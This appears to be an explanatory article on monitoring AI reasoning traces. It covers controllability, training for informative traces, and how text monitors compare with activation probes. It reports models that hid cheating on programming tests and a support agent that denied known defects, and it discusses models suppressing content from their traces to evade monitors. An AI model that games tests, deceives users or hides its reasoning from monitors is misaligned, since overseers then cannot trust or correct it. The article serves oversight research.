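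OpenAI studied what drives this ability and found that it improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e raised to the average of −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it ½ has a perplexity of 2. Lowering this number is what pretraining is for, so developers can hardly avoid the effect without giving up better base models. Some changes of architecture also improved reasoning without a trace, which developers have more freedom to accept or refuse. Korbak and colleagues had suggested that they weigh the loss of readable traces before adopting a new architecture, and document the decision.

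### What does it mean if a model can't change how it writes?

As models rely less on their traces to solve problems, monitoring depends more on their tendency to write out their reasoning openly. Researchers test how strong this tendency is by telling a model to change how it writes its trace and measuring how well it complies, which OpenAI calls controllability. A model with low controllability seems easier to monitor, since it has trouble keeping things out of its trace even when told to.

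Control might be low for two very different reasons. The first is that the text may be part of the computation. A model that leaves out the 115 may be unable to divide it by 12, and training it to follow instructions more reliably would not change that. The second is that the model may never have practiced writing its reasoning in other styles. Developers train models extensively to follow instructions about their answers, but the traces they train on are mostly in one style, and an outcome reward gives no credit for writing in another. In that case, the copying explanation would predict low control because the model has learned only one genre.

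If the reasoning text is part of the computation, a model that learns through training to leave things out of it should get more problems wrong. If the model only lacked practice at controlling what it writes, training should give it that control without reducing its accuracy.

OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase control, so low control in earlier models was not a fixed limit. This favours lack of practice as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the computation requires some of the text. When Wang and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B from writing "wait", its accuracy barely changed, whereas altering the numbers in a trace often changed the answer. Lack of practice is therefore the likelier explanation if a model can't stop saying "wait", while the demands of the computation are a plausible one if it can't leave out its intermediate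 results. A single controllability score covering both kinds of text would hide this difference.

AISI's results don't settle the matter either. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to do so throughout traces tens of thousands of words long. Longer traces may include more content that the model needs, or give it more chances to fall back on an old habit. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions to do so.

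OpenAI concludes from its study that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. It acknowledges that the abilities to reason without a trace and to control the trace are imperfect proxies, since they show what a model can do rather than what it does. A model that could leave its reasoning out of the trace might still write it down. For example, Anwar and colleagues note that Google describes Gemini 4 Argon as generally putting its reasoning into words but able to suppress information when instructed.

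Training accidents provide some evidence about what models do by default. OpenAI discovered that it had unintentionally graded the traces of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. This result is compatible with Google's, because a reward's effect on a trace should depend on what the reward penalises and how strongly.

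### Training models to write more informative traces

If training can make traces less informative, it may also be able to make them more informative. Xiong and colleagues report that the early stages of reinforcement learning sometimes improve monitorability with no special effort, but that the improvement depends heavily on the training data, especially its variety.

Anwar and colleagues tried to produce the improvement deliberately. Rewarding a model when a monitor reads it correctly is risky, because the model may learn to satisfy that particular monitor. They instead rewarded traces that carry information about the output. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same request, and each trace earns

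reward = ln(probability of its output given this trace ÷ average probability of that output given all the traces) ÷ length of the output

Suppose a model writes four traces, and the first ends in a certain program. The model's probability of writing that program is 0.8 after the first trace, but only 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the first trace's reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.16, before the division by length. If the program were equally likely after all four traces, the ratio would be 1 and the reward zero. A model therefore gains no reward from planning, doubting and checking in stock phrases that would fit any output.

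The method concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes to the outputs that follow from a given trace, because otherwise a model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues applied this to models whose traces other training had spoiled. One, a Qwen model, cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and seldom revealed this in its trace. Another, a GPT-oss model, played a customer-support agent and denied known product defects.

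| | Cheating programmer: before | After | Customer support: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of it that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Uncaught cases per 100 | 85 | 17 | 34 | 2 |

The last row follows from the other two. Most of the programmer's improvement came from better behaviour rather than better monitoring. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cases, the uncaught ones would have fallen to 26. Anwar and colleagues confirmed that the model had mainly moved towards traces that already led it to write correct code. Before training, its traces often described a general solution when its program only contained the expected test results. After training, the description matched the program more often.

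Extra length doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers rewarded the programmer for writing more, until its traces were about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

Gains were smaller for the GPT-oss model that had learned to write shorter traces. On hard science questions, the new training restored 56% of the lost rating for coverage and legibility while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24% of the lost rating. The science questions resembled those used in the training, so the benefit may not carry over fully to other subjects.

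These results are encouraging, but they come mostly from models that researchers had damaged on purpose. Anwar and colleagues say it isn't yet known whether the gains will hold up after further training or in models that actively try to avoid detection. Their training didn't meaningfully increase controllability on the science questions after they adjusted for length. This is a good sign, because training for clearer traces would defeat its purpose if it also taught models to manage what they reveal.

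### Reading markers, text and activations

An overseer who monitors a model using words such as "wait" has to measure what those words indicate in that model, and repeat the measurement for each new version. Reinforcement learning made "wait" a better sign of errors in one OLMo 3 model, but two related models showed smaller or opposite changes. Repeating Kou and colleagues' planted-error test would show whether the meaning of such a word has changed.

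Smaller changes take more traces to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 50 planted errors per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 47% to 74%. Detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 correct steps per version. A developer that tests only a handful of traces will notice only large changes in what a marker means.

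Counting words of doubt is a poor way to judge how careful a model has been. Models often use these words most on easy problems, and the two self-checks in the geometry trace show how little a general expression of doubt may accomplish. Checking whether the model acted on its doubt is more informative. If a developer rewarded expressions of doubt, the count would become even less reliable, because the model could earn the reward just by writing the words.

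A trace that raises no suspicion is also weaker evidence than a suspicious one. After its new training, the programming model cheated in 26.6% of cases, and the monitor flagged 37.4% of those and 3.9% of the rest. Out of 100 programs, it would flag about 10 that cheated and 3 that didn't, so a flag would be right about 78% of the time. About 17 of the 87 programs it didn't flag would also have cheated, so a clean trace lowers the chance of cheating only from 27% to 19%.

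Probes can supply some of what the text lacks. In a further experiment, Anwar and colleagues cut off traces from a small model distilled from R1 and tried to predict whether the finished response to a harmful request would be safe. One monitor, a Qwen model, read the text, and a probe read the activations at the last token. The table gives the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, for which guessing would score 50%:

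| Set of requests | Text monitor: before training | After | Probe: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The probe did better than the text monitor every time, and training for informative traces helped both. But a probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to find, while a person or model reading the text can notice a problem nobody thought to label. Probes also need access to the model's activations, which developers have and outside overseers usually don't.

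Combining the two monitors helps more if they miss different responses. If each misses 30% of unsafe responses and their misses are independent, only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both. If they miss exactly the same responses, 30% will. Anwar and colleagues scored the two separately, so an overseer who wants to combine them would first have to measure how often they miss the same responses, and count the extra false alarms from using both.
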